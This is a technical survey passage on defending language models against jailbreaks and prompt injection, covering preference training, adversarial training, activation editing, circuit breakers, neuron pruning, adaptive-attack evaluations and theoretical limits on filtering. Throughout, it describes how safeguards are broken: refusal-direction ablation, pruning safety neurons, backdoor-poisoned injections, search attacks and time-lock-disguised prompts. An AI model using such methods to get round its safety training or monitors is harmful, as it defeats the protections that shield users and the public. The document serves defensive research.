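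where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose after some training the preferred response has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7 times as likely as before, and the rejected one has −3, which makes it about one-twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the loss is about 0.47. The strength of the next update is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to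 degenerate.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the preferred response would have become less likely. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the answers are still good, so engineers have to test their quality separately.

SecAlign builds its preference pairs with a script, so nobody has to write attacks or judge answers. In one example, the instruction is to write a Python function, and the data specifies that the function should determine whether a number is prime. The script adds a question from another example, "Do dinosaurs exist?", to the end of the data. The preferred response is the function. The rejected response is "No, dinosaurs are extinct", which the public dataset already contains as the correct answer to the other example. In 90% of cases the script adds only the new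 instruction, and in the other 10% it first adds text that makes the original task look finished.

On Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log-probability of the rejected responses to about −140, and SecAlign reduced it to about −300 without making the preferred responses less likely. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest of three optimised attacks succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign, although neither defence's training included such attacks. However, the injection was always an instruction to print "Hacked!", and an attack counted as successful only if the answer began with that word, so a model that completed the user's task first and then obeyed the injection would have been scored as resisting it.

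StruQ and SecAlign also depend on clean training data. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) poisoned 2% of a model's earlier instruction data with a trigger phrase. Injections wrapped in that phrase then succeeded in at least 96% of phishing tests, even with either defence in place.

The same training works for other threats if the developer changes the response pairs. Against jailbreaks, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. In every case, the developer specifies only the responses and makes no assumption about where in the network the unsafe behaviour lies.

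### Adversarial training

StruQ and SecAlign are simplified forms of adversarial training, which researchers first developed for image classifiers. In its full form, it looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst attack:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x in C(x₀) of L(θ, x, y) ].

Here x₀ is an ordinary input, C(x₀) is the set of versions an attacker could make from it, and y is the desired behaviour. The inner search finds the version on which the current model does worst, and the outer step adjusts the weights to handle it.

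A fixed attack only approximates the inner maximum, because its loss can never exceed that of the worst attack and may be far below it. Suppose the attacker could add any of three lines to the invoice, with losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.0. Training on the first line would change the model very little and might leave the third as dangerous as before. The worst attack also changes as the weights change, so a set prepared in advance can't keep up with it. Searching for the worst attack at every step takes a lot of computing time. GCG takes more than 30 minutes per example according to Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, so a single pass over 1,000 examples would take over 500 hours. SecAlign therefore uses simple attacks written before training starts.

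Even a genuine search for attacks protects a model only against the kinds it can find. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, compared Mistral-7B-Instruct with R2D2, a related model that its developers had trained against GCG. GCG succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral and 8% on R2D2. PAIR, which produces jailbreaks in fluent text, succeeded 70% and 60% of the time. R2D2 also scored lower for conversation quality, at 6.0 out of 10 compared with Mistral's 7.6. The models differ in other parts of their training, so the comparison is rough, but the benefit was clearly much smaller against PAIR, which was unfamiliar to R2D2.

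### Directions in activation space

Representation editing treats a token's activations at one layer, typically several thousand numbers, as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. To find the direction for refusal, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) follows a method by Andy Arditi and colleagues. It averages the activations for prompts that the model refused, does the same for prompts that it answered, and subtracts:

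r = mean(refused) − mean(answered).

Dividing r by its length gives a direction u of length 1. The difference could reflect the prompts' subject matter rather than refusal, so the paper checks that adding the direction makes the model refuse and removing it makes the model answer.

Engineers can then edit an activation v in three ways. In the formulas, ⟨v,u⟩ is the projection of v onto u, or how far v extends in the direction of u.

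- Additive steering: v′ = v + αu
- Ablation: v′ = v − ⟨v,u⟩u
- Affine editing: v′ = v − (⟨v,u⟩ − b)u

Steering moves every activation by the same amount α. Ablation sets the projection to zero, and affine editing sets it to a chosen value b, often the midpoint between the two groups' average projections. For example, in two dimensions, let u = (1, 0). If the groups have average projections of 3 and −1, the midpoint is b = 1. The activation v = (2.5, 4) has a projection of 2.5, so affine editing subtracts 1.5 from the first number and gives (1, 4). The second number is unrelated to the concept and stays the same. The table adds a second activation and the other two edits.

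| Original activation | Steering with α = −2 | Ablation | Affine editing with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 4) | (0.5, 4) | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |
| (−2, 4) | (−4, 4) | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |

Steering leaves the two activations as far apart as before, so the result depends on the prompt. Ablation moves both to zero, which here is closer to the second group's average of −1 than to the first group's 3. If the first group were men and the second women, ablation would make everyone look slightly more like women. Affine editing moves both activations to 1, the midpoint between the two averages. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) uses it this way to reduce race and gender bias in hiring decisions.

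Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) proposed affine editing in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* because zero is rarely a neutral value and can be far from any activation the model normally produces. On one model, a version of RWKV, ablating the refusal direction produced strings of digits and word fragments. Affine editing with the target set at the "answered" group's average removed the refusal and produced fluent text that began to explain how to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Setting the target at the "refused" group's average made Llama-3-8B-Instruct decline to give career advice. Marshall and colleagues also had to choose the layer by inspecting results. Layers near the middle of the network worked best, and a bad choice had no effect or produced nonsense.

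Engineers can apply steering and ablation each time the model computes an answer, or build them into the stored weights. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) points out that building them into the weights adds no computation per request.

All three edits rely on the assumption that a single direction captures the concept and stays the same across prompts. This may be too simple for refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averages, and describes cones that contain many such directions. If several directions can produce a refusal, editing one may leave the others in place.

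### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, the method that Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed, use training to change the activations that occur while a model writes harmful text. The training needs a set of harmful texts, a set of harmless ones to preserve normal behaviour, and a frozen copy of the original model. For a harmful text, the representation-rerouting loss is

L = max(0, cos(h₀, h)),

where h₀ is the frozen copy's activation, h is the activation of the model in training, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If h₀ is (1, 0) and h has moved to (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0.6. At (0, 1) it is zero, and the max function removes any incentive to go further. The new activation is then unrelated to the one that would have led to the harmful answer, so the answer breaks down. For harmless texts, a second loss penalises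 any distance between h and h₀. The rerouting loss has more influence early in training, and by the end the two have equal weight.

A model that already refuses harmful requests seldom produces the activations that this training needs. To elicit them, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers. This trains the model to stop partway through a harmful answer, as it would have to if a jailbreak had overcome its refusal. Across a standard set of attacks, the average success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38% to 4%, and conversation quality barely changed.

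The method assumes that harmful answers have similar activations whatever prompt led to them. If so, a developer needs examples of harmful answers but doesn't need to foresee the attacks. The assumption fails for some conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that 54% of attacks that approached their goal over several turns succeeded against the circuit-breaker model. The model's activations for the final answer looked mostly benign.

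### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector records what fine-tuning did to the weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning on some task, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀. To remove a behaviour, engineers deliberately train a copy of the model to show it and then move the original the opposite way:

θ = θ₀ − λτ,

where λ sets the size of the step. If training on toxic comments raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.58, subtracting the vector with λ = 1 lowers that weight from 0.50 to 0.42. A large λ can damage other abilities, so *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), for example, requires the edited model to keep at least 95% of its performance on an unrelated task.

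*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reports that subtracting a "toxic vector", the weight changes produced by training on toxic comments, cut the share of toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large from 4.8% to 0.8% and hardly changed its ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning the model on non-toxic text worked less well. But a model trained on toxic comments also learns about grammar, tone and the format of the data, and subtraction removes some of that too. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction could not reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B without harming other skills. Subtraction worked better after removing from the toxic vector everything it shared with the vectors of seven unrelated models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels.

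### Spreading safe behaviour through the network

Ordinary safety training does not specify which weights produce a refusal, and only a few do. Several attacks find the responsible neurons, the individual units within a layer, and prune them by setting their weights to zero. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites studies in which pruning 1–5% of neurons removed most of a model's safety training and little of its general ability. This matters for models whose weights anyone can download, where an input filter offers no protection because the attacker can run the model without it.

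Dashtbani and Dmitrienko use such an attack, TwinBreak, in training. TwinBreak gives the model pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and scores each neuron by the average difference in its activation between the two. It prunes the top 1% in each layer and repeats this five times to produce a ranked list of safety-critical neurons. The defence then prunes these neurons gradually, starting with the highest scores, while DPO trains the rest of the model to keep refusing. The training set has 1,000 safety preferences and 1,000 harmless examples. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of the listed neurons, and the method then restores them.

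The table shows the effect on four small models. The first two attacks change the model's internals, and their average scores range from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a fully useful harmful answer). The last column gives the average success rate of ten kinds of reworded prompt, such as role-play and appeals to authority.

| Model | TwinBreak | Refusal-direction ablation | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
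| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The gains come largely from the pruning. On Gemma, the same DPO training without pruning reduced the TwinBreak score only to 0.52, and pruning random neurons gave 0.50. Pruning all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, probably because the model had to relearn refusal almost from scratch. When TwinBreak pruned for 15 rounds instead of five, the four defended models' scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below those of the undefended models.

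In a comparison on Llama-3-8B, reworded prompts succeeded 16% of the time against circuit breakers, slightly less often than against Addition by Subtraction. But a second pruning attack, NeuroStrike, scored 0.79 against the circuit-breaker model and 0.03 against the Addition by Subtraction model. A model can therefore resist hostile prompts while its safe behaviour still depends on a few neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not directly measure how widely that behaviour had spread across neurons, and they excluded attackers who fine-tune the model again.

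### Matching activations before the answer begins

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so training on their outputs takes more compute and attackers have more text to manipulate. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, instead train on the model's activations just before the chain of thought starts. Each training example pairs a clean prompt with an attacked version. For prompt injection, the clean prompt is the user's task and document without the injected instruction. For jailbreaks, it is the harmful request in plain words, which the model usually refuses.

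The two prompts end with the same tokens, usually about six, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

L = Σ ‖h(attacked) − h₀(clean)‖²,

summed over these tokens and all layers, where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ is the activation in the original model. The model learns to begin its answer in the same internal state as if the attack were absent. ACT therefore assumes that the model has largely decided how to respond by the time it reaches those tokens.

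Shah and colleagues compared ACT with output-level training, which uses the same prompts but teaches the model to reproduce its full response to the clean prompt. They then trained a separate attacker model against each defended model. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded, with 40 attempts per task for jailbreaks and eight for prompt injection.

| Model | Jailbreaks: none / output-level / ACT | Prompt injection: none / output-level / ACT |
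|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% / 1% / 1% | 100% / 57% / 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 30% / 0% | 96% / 94% / 59% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% / 36% / 14% | 100% / 81% / 63% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% / 57% / 33% | 100% / 98% / 96% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% / 15% / 0% | 91% / 43% / 50% |

ACT did at least as well as output-level training in nine of the ten comparisons, but it stopped jailbreaks far more reliably than injections. Static tests would have hidden this difference, because fixed injections of the same kind succeeded less than 1% of the time against ACT on Qwen3-8B. ACT also reduced general ability more than output-level training did. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 3 to 8 points in the ACT models trained against jailbreaks, compared with at most about 2 points for output-level training.

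Two further experiments support the assumption behind ACT. Shah and colleagues replaced the model's chain of thought with reasoning in favour of complying with a jailbreak. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models with output-level training often complied. They also averaged the difference between the trained and original activations to get a steering direction. On Qwen3-8B, adding enough of it to the original model made it refuse nearly all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the ACT model undid most of the defence. Both effects were as clear on only one of the other four models, so a single direction may not explain the defence in general.

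The prompt injection tests of ACT used single exchanges with the untrusted text in the prompt. They did not cover an assistant that fetches an invoice with a tool partway through a longer task.

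## Do defences on either side withstand attackers who adapt to them?

Activation consistency training stopped fixed injections far more reliably than injections from an attacker trained against it. Most published defences had been tested only against fixed attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 defences against attackers that adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

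### How the study attacked the defences

In every attack in the study, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to the goal and built new ones from the best. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose new tokens. Nasr and colleagues used them only on RPO, because they consider such methods still unreliable for text. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack by rewarding attempts that score well. In the search method, a language model writes variations on earlier attempts and a second model scores them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per task. The fourth type of attack came from people competing in a public contest.

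The study distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can observe its activations. A black-box attacker can only send inputs, and receives either the model's output probabilities or, at the lowest level, just the finished text. The attacker's access varied by defence. The reinforcement-learning attack on circuit breakers and RPO could use the probability that the model gave to a harmful answer. The search method used against the detectors received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, whereas a commercial filter usually reveals only whether it blocked the message.

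For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and they mostly kept the benchmark from the paper that introduced the defence. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers sometimes exploited the scoring instead of breaking the defence. They warn that attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, since the benchmarks and attacks varied.

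### Results on the input side

Most of the prompt injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent reads messages and calls tools. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, in the static test and then under the search attack. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers fine-tuned to recognise attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. The last column shows Meta-SecAlign, a weight-side successor to SecAlign built by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B. The top row shows it alone, and below that it is combined with an input-side defence.

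| Input-side defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
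| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |

The study's headline 1% success rate for static attacks under spotlighting and sandwiching comes from adding spotlighting to Meta-SecAlign, which alone had cut the rate to 5%. On Gemini, spotlighting made almost no difference even to the static attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack's success rate was 0% with no defence, so a developer could have added any filter and reported a perfect result.

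PIGuard resisted attacks best, but Gemini completed only 39% of AgentDojo's tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. They also conclude that spotlighting and sandwiching add no robustness. The GPT-5 Mini results don't quite support this, since spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. However, the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs. The team expects a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

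RPO, the safety prompt optimised against jailbreaks, did no better. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%.

Two further defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a hidden key while reading the input, and treats failure to repeat the key as a sign of injection. The attack evaded the detector in every case and made the protected model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time on a substitute task and raises an alarm if the same tool calls recur. On Llama-3.3-70B, 95% of attacks succeeded against MELON.

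### Results on the weight side

Circuit breakers failed against 100% of the reinforcement-learning attacks on HarmBench, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for static attacks on AgentDojo, but the search attack raised it to 96%. The fine-tuning did slow the attacker, raising the median number of queries before the first success from 14 on the original Llama model to 37 on Meta-SecAlign, counting only the scenarios that the attack eventually broke.

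The Llama results cannot establish which side is stronger, even though both sides faced the same scenarios and the same search. The study was an attempt to break defences, and its attacks succeeded on both sides. The final attack success rate was 96% against Meta-SecAlign and between 61% and 100% against the input-side defences in the table, with most rates too close to 100% to separate the defences. The comparison is also uneven, because the attacker saw the detectors' scores, the figure for Protect AI leaves out some tasks, and Llama with PIGuard completed only 31% of ordinary tasks, compared with 73% for Meta-SecAlign.

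The team left out agents that commit to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because injected text cannot redirect such agents in most of the scenarios. These designs are neither input-side nor weight-side. They suit only some tasks, since an assistant that has to act on an email's contents, for example, cannot plan everything in advance.

### The contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built on AgentDojo. Participants typed an injection into a web page and watched the agent respond step by step, without knowing whether a defence was present. The shortest successful injection won. Every challenge was solved, and participants produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

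Contest participants and the search method both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The participants together broke all of them, and the search broke 69%. Because a crowd has an advantage over one program with one run, Nasr and colleagues also compared the search with individuals. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75%, and the search outperformed the other two.

The attack success rate per submission is a poor measure of a defence's strength, because it averages over beginners and experts and includes submissions from people who kept shortening texts that already worked. With spotlighting, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini-2.5 Flash but fell from 10.9% to 2.7% on Grok 4.

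### The lesson from image models

Researchers had learned much the same lesson from image classifiers a decade earlier. Small changes to a photograph's pixels, often too slight to notice, can make a classifier mislabel it. Many published defences trained the classifier on a fixed set of altered images, and new alterations soon defeated them. Full adversarial training, which searches for the worst attack at every step, did give some real robustness. The three weight-side defences in the study all learned from fixed examples, so they were always likely to fail.

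The inner search is much harder for text, because a program can change a pixel value slightly but has to replace a whole token. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reports that the text attacks of the time often missed harmful inputs even when the researchers knew that such inputs existed. Image attacks on models that accept both text and images worked far better. The paper conjectured that stronger text attacks would follow, and the 2025 results confirm this. However, training still can't use the strongest attacks on language models. Simple programs beat people at fooling image classifiers, but people still beat programs at fooling language models, and no developer can run a contest between human attackers at every training step. SecPO, a later defence covered under prompt injection, is one attempt to solve this problem.

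### Is an attacker with unlimited attempts a fair test?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, as is customary in security research. They wanted to find out whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day offers far less protection than a cipher, which no existing computer could break in a practical amount of time.

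Real attackers have limited budgets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives every attack of the same type an equal number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may expose the sender. *Fair ASR* (2026) also argues for a shared budget, because success depends strongly on the number of attempts and most evaluations let each attack keep its own settings. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 1%, this chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. The same defence can therefore look strong or weak depending on how many attempts the testers allow.

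But the limits would have to be very tight for the defences in the 2025 study to hold. On Gemini, the median number of queries to the first success was 14 with spotlighting, 14 with sandwiching and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker restricted to 20 attempts a day would need only a few days. Later tests that allowed only a few rounds also found successful attacks. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) gave attackers three rounds of refinement against a guard for agents that load add-on skills. The guard cut the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but in the hardest category, specification integrity, the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) allows ten rounds to an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its weights, which is probably closer to what a capable outsider could do.

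Another option is to measure the attacker's cost. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget spent per harmful task, b, by the attack success rate:

c = b / ASR.

It then divides the result for the defended model by the result for the undefended one. Suppose an attacker averages 20 queries per task on the undefended model and succeeds on 80% of tasks, which works out to 25 queries per success. If the attacker averages 60 queries per task on the defended model and succeeds on 30% of tasks, each success takes 200 queries, eight times as many as without the defence.

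Account bans add to the effort an attack takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure the added time. Testers try to evade the safeguards without losing their accounts, and evaluators add time to their score whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If an attack needs 300 flagged attempts, the service bans an account after five flags, and a replacement takes two hours to obtain, the attacker needs 60 accounts and about 120 hours to get them. That would discourage a casual user, though perhaps not an organised group.

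Bans matter most for attacks that need many queries. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) automated an attack on leading commercial safeguards, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack needed hundreds of thousands of queries, which they sent from accounts exempt from bans, so they recommend monitoring for patterns across many requests. A guard model helps even when it misses the final attack, because it has flagged many of the failed attempts before it. A model that only refuses leaves no such record unless the operator also counts refusals.

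Prompt injection is harder to police in this way because the attacker can practise on their own account, or on a similar system elsewhere, and then send the finished text to the victim once. The service receives a single message, in the session of an innocent user it has no reason to ban.

Some evidence suggests that layered safeguards now take more effort to break. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. However, the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. This is a large gain if defences are judged by the effort needed to break them, but no gain by the standard of Nasr and colleagues.

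### What the attacker can see and change

MELON provides a rare measurement of how much attackers gain from knowing a defence's design. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

What the model reveals in its replies may matter more. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) treats an attack as a process of gathering information, and derives a minimum number of queries

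N = log(1/ε) / I,

where ε is the attacker's acceptable error rate and I is the information that each reply gives about the target. For an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs about 6.6 bits. At 0.01 bits per reply this takes some 660 queries, and at 0.51 bits only 13. The paper estimates that showing output probabilities or the model's reasoning adds about half a bit per query, and that in its experiments this cut the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. Hiding both is a cheap precaution for a company that serves its model over the internet.

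None of this applies once an attacker has the weights. Someone who can fine-tune a model can often remove the safeguards trained into it. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences meant to prevent this, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. External guards don't protect a model if the developer releases its weights without them.

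### Theoretical limits on filtering

The evidence so far concerns particular defences, and a better one might hold up better. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that no filter can work for every model if it is much weaker than the model it protects.

The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until the reader has done a set amount of computation. A standard version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With r = 2, n = 55 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the solution is 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can instead reduce the exponent 2¹⁰ modulo (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40, which gives 24, and then compute 2²⁴ modulo 55. This also gives 16 but takes only four squarings and one multiplication. When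 n is the product of two very large primes and t is in the billions, the creator still finishes almost at once. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and as far as anyone knows, extra processors do not speed this up.

A harmful request can be locked in such a puzzle and disguised as a harmless prompt. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. The model runs long enough to recover the request and answer it. A related theorem covers filters that rewrite the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, provided they make only limited changes.

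The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals, and that there is a wide variety of innocent prompts, which the filter must let through. Most importantly, the theorem states that *there exists* a model for which filtering fails. The model constructed in the proof looks for puzzles and obeys what it finds, behaviour that the 2025 version of the paper concedes may be contrived. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to every filter-based system, but the proof rules out only a weak filter that is safe for every model. A filter for one particular chatbot could still succeed.

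A revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds small experiments. Of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma, another small guard. Small guards could miss this many attacks with or without the theorem. The more relevant test disguised the prompts so that they took extra work to understand, and the share that got past Llama Guard 2 rose to between 66% and 88%.

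Ball and colleagues also prove that an output filter can fail even if it runs longer than the model. The proof assumes a kind of harm that becomes apparent only when someone uses the output in the world. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this theorem in its own formal language.

The input-filter theorem does not rule out a guard with computing power similar to the model's and access to its internals. Linear probes partly fit this description, since they read what the protected model has already computed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues for such methods because an external guard cannot observe the model's internal states. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) considers activation monitors harder to bypass than text filters in many cases. Both papers argue that probes avoid one known obstacle, but an adaptive attacker may still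 find a way to fool the probe and the model together.

### Theoretical limits on training

On the weight side, the main result is older. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Safety training makes α small. But a language model adapts to its context, so every sentence in the prompt that is typical of P₋ shifts weight towards that part. If β measures how easily a sentence distinguishes the two, a prompt of

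(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's behaviour within ε of the bad part's. From tests on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With values of 18 and 5, and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. At that setting, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. Making it another thousand times rarer would raise the answer only to 5.7, or six sentences.

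A fixed safety prompt, an input-side defence, also delays attackers without stopping them. The length of an attack that is guaranteed to succeed grows in proportion to the length of the safety prompt. In an experiment on Llama-2-13B-chat, a safety prompt delayed the change in the model's behaviour by about one sentence.

The framework requires α to be greater than zero and the bad part to stay bad whatever the prompt. It also assumes that nothing inspects the prompt before it reaches the model, so a guard model could block an attack that the theorem guarantees would work on the model alone. Nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the experiments used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in. They also tested traits such as disagreeableness, which are very different from instructions for a weapon.

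The closest evidence on this question comes from representation editing. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that, under its own assumptions, steering the activations can guarantee good behaviour. At small steering strengths, alignment rises in proportion to the strength, while helpfulness falls with its square. This favours light steering, but a guarantee against a determined attacker may need strong steering.

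Other theorems reach similar conclusions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) concludes from the variety of harmful answers in the training data that jailbreaks are unavoidable with high probability. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that, if a model's response is a sufficiently smooth function of its input, a single set of weights cannot exactly meet one target on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs. The proof does not rule out a model that comes very close to both targets, which would satisfy most users.

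Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, combine the two lines of argument. Safety training makes harmful answers rarer without eliminating them, and a filter with limited computing power then misses some of those that remain. In their tests on a range of models, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate always levelled off above zero. However, they identified harmful outputs largely by keywords, so a safe answer containing a flagged word would count as harmful however good the filter was. Some of the outputs still counted as harmful may be such answers.

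## Which side protects better against jailbreaks?

Theory does not rule out a strong guard that protects one particular chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested such a guard, called Constitutional Classifiers, against thousands of hours of human attacks. The results are good evidence that a guard can stop most jailbreaks with acceptable drawbacks. However, the current version monitors the model's answers and activations as well as the user's request, so its success is not purely input-side. The evidence for weight-side training is weaker, and the closest direct comparison of the two approaches has no consistent winner.

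### Training a guard from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which here means jailbreaks that work on most questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice trying to make such a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't check whether they are right, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use.

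Sharma and colleagues train two classifiers using a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model with no training in harmlessness writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates these examples, paraphrases them and wraps them in known jailbreaks, and the model also invents new attacks. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and fine-tune the classifiers on the combined data. Examples from the permitted categories train the classifiers not to flag innocent questions close to a forbidden subject. To cover a new danger, developers change the rules and generate new examples.

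The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads only the answer and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer partway through.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response.

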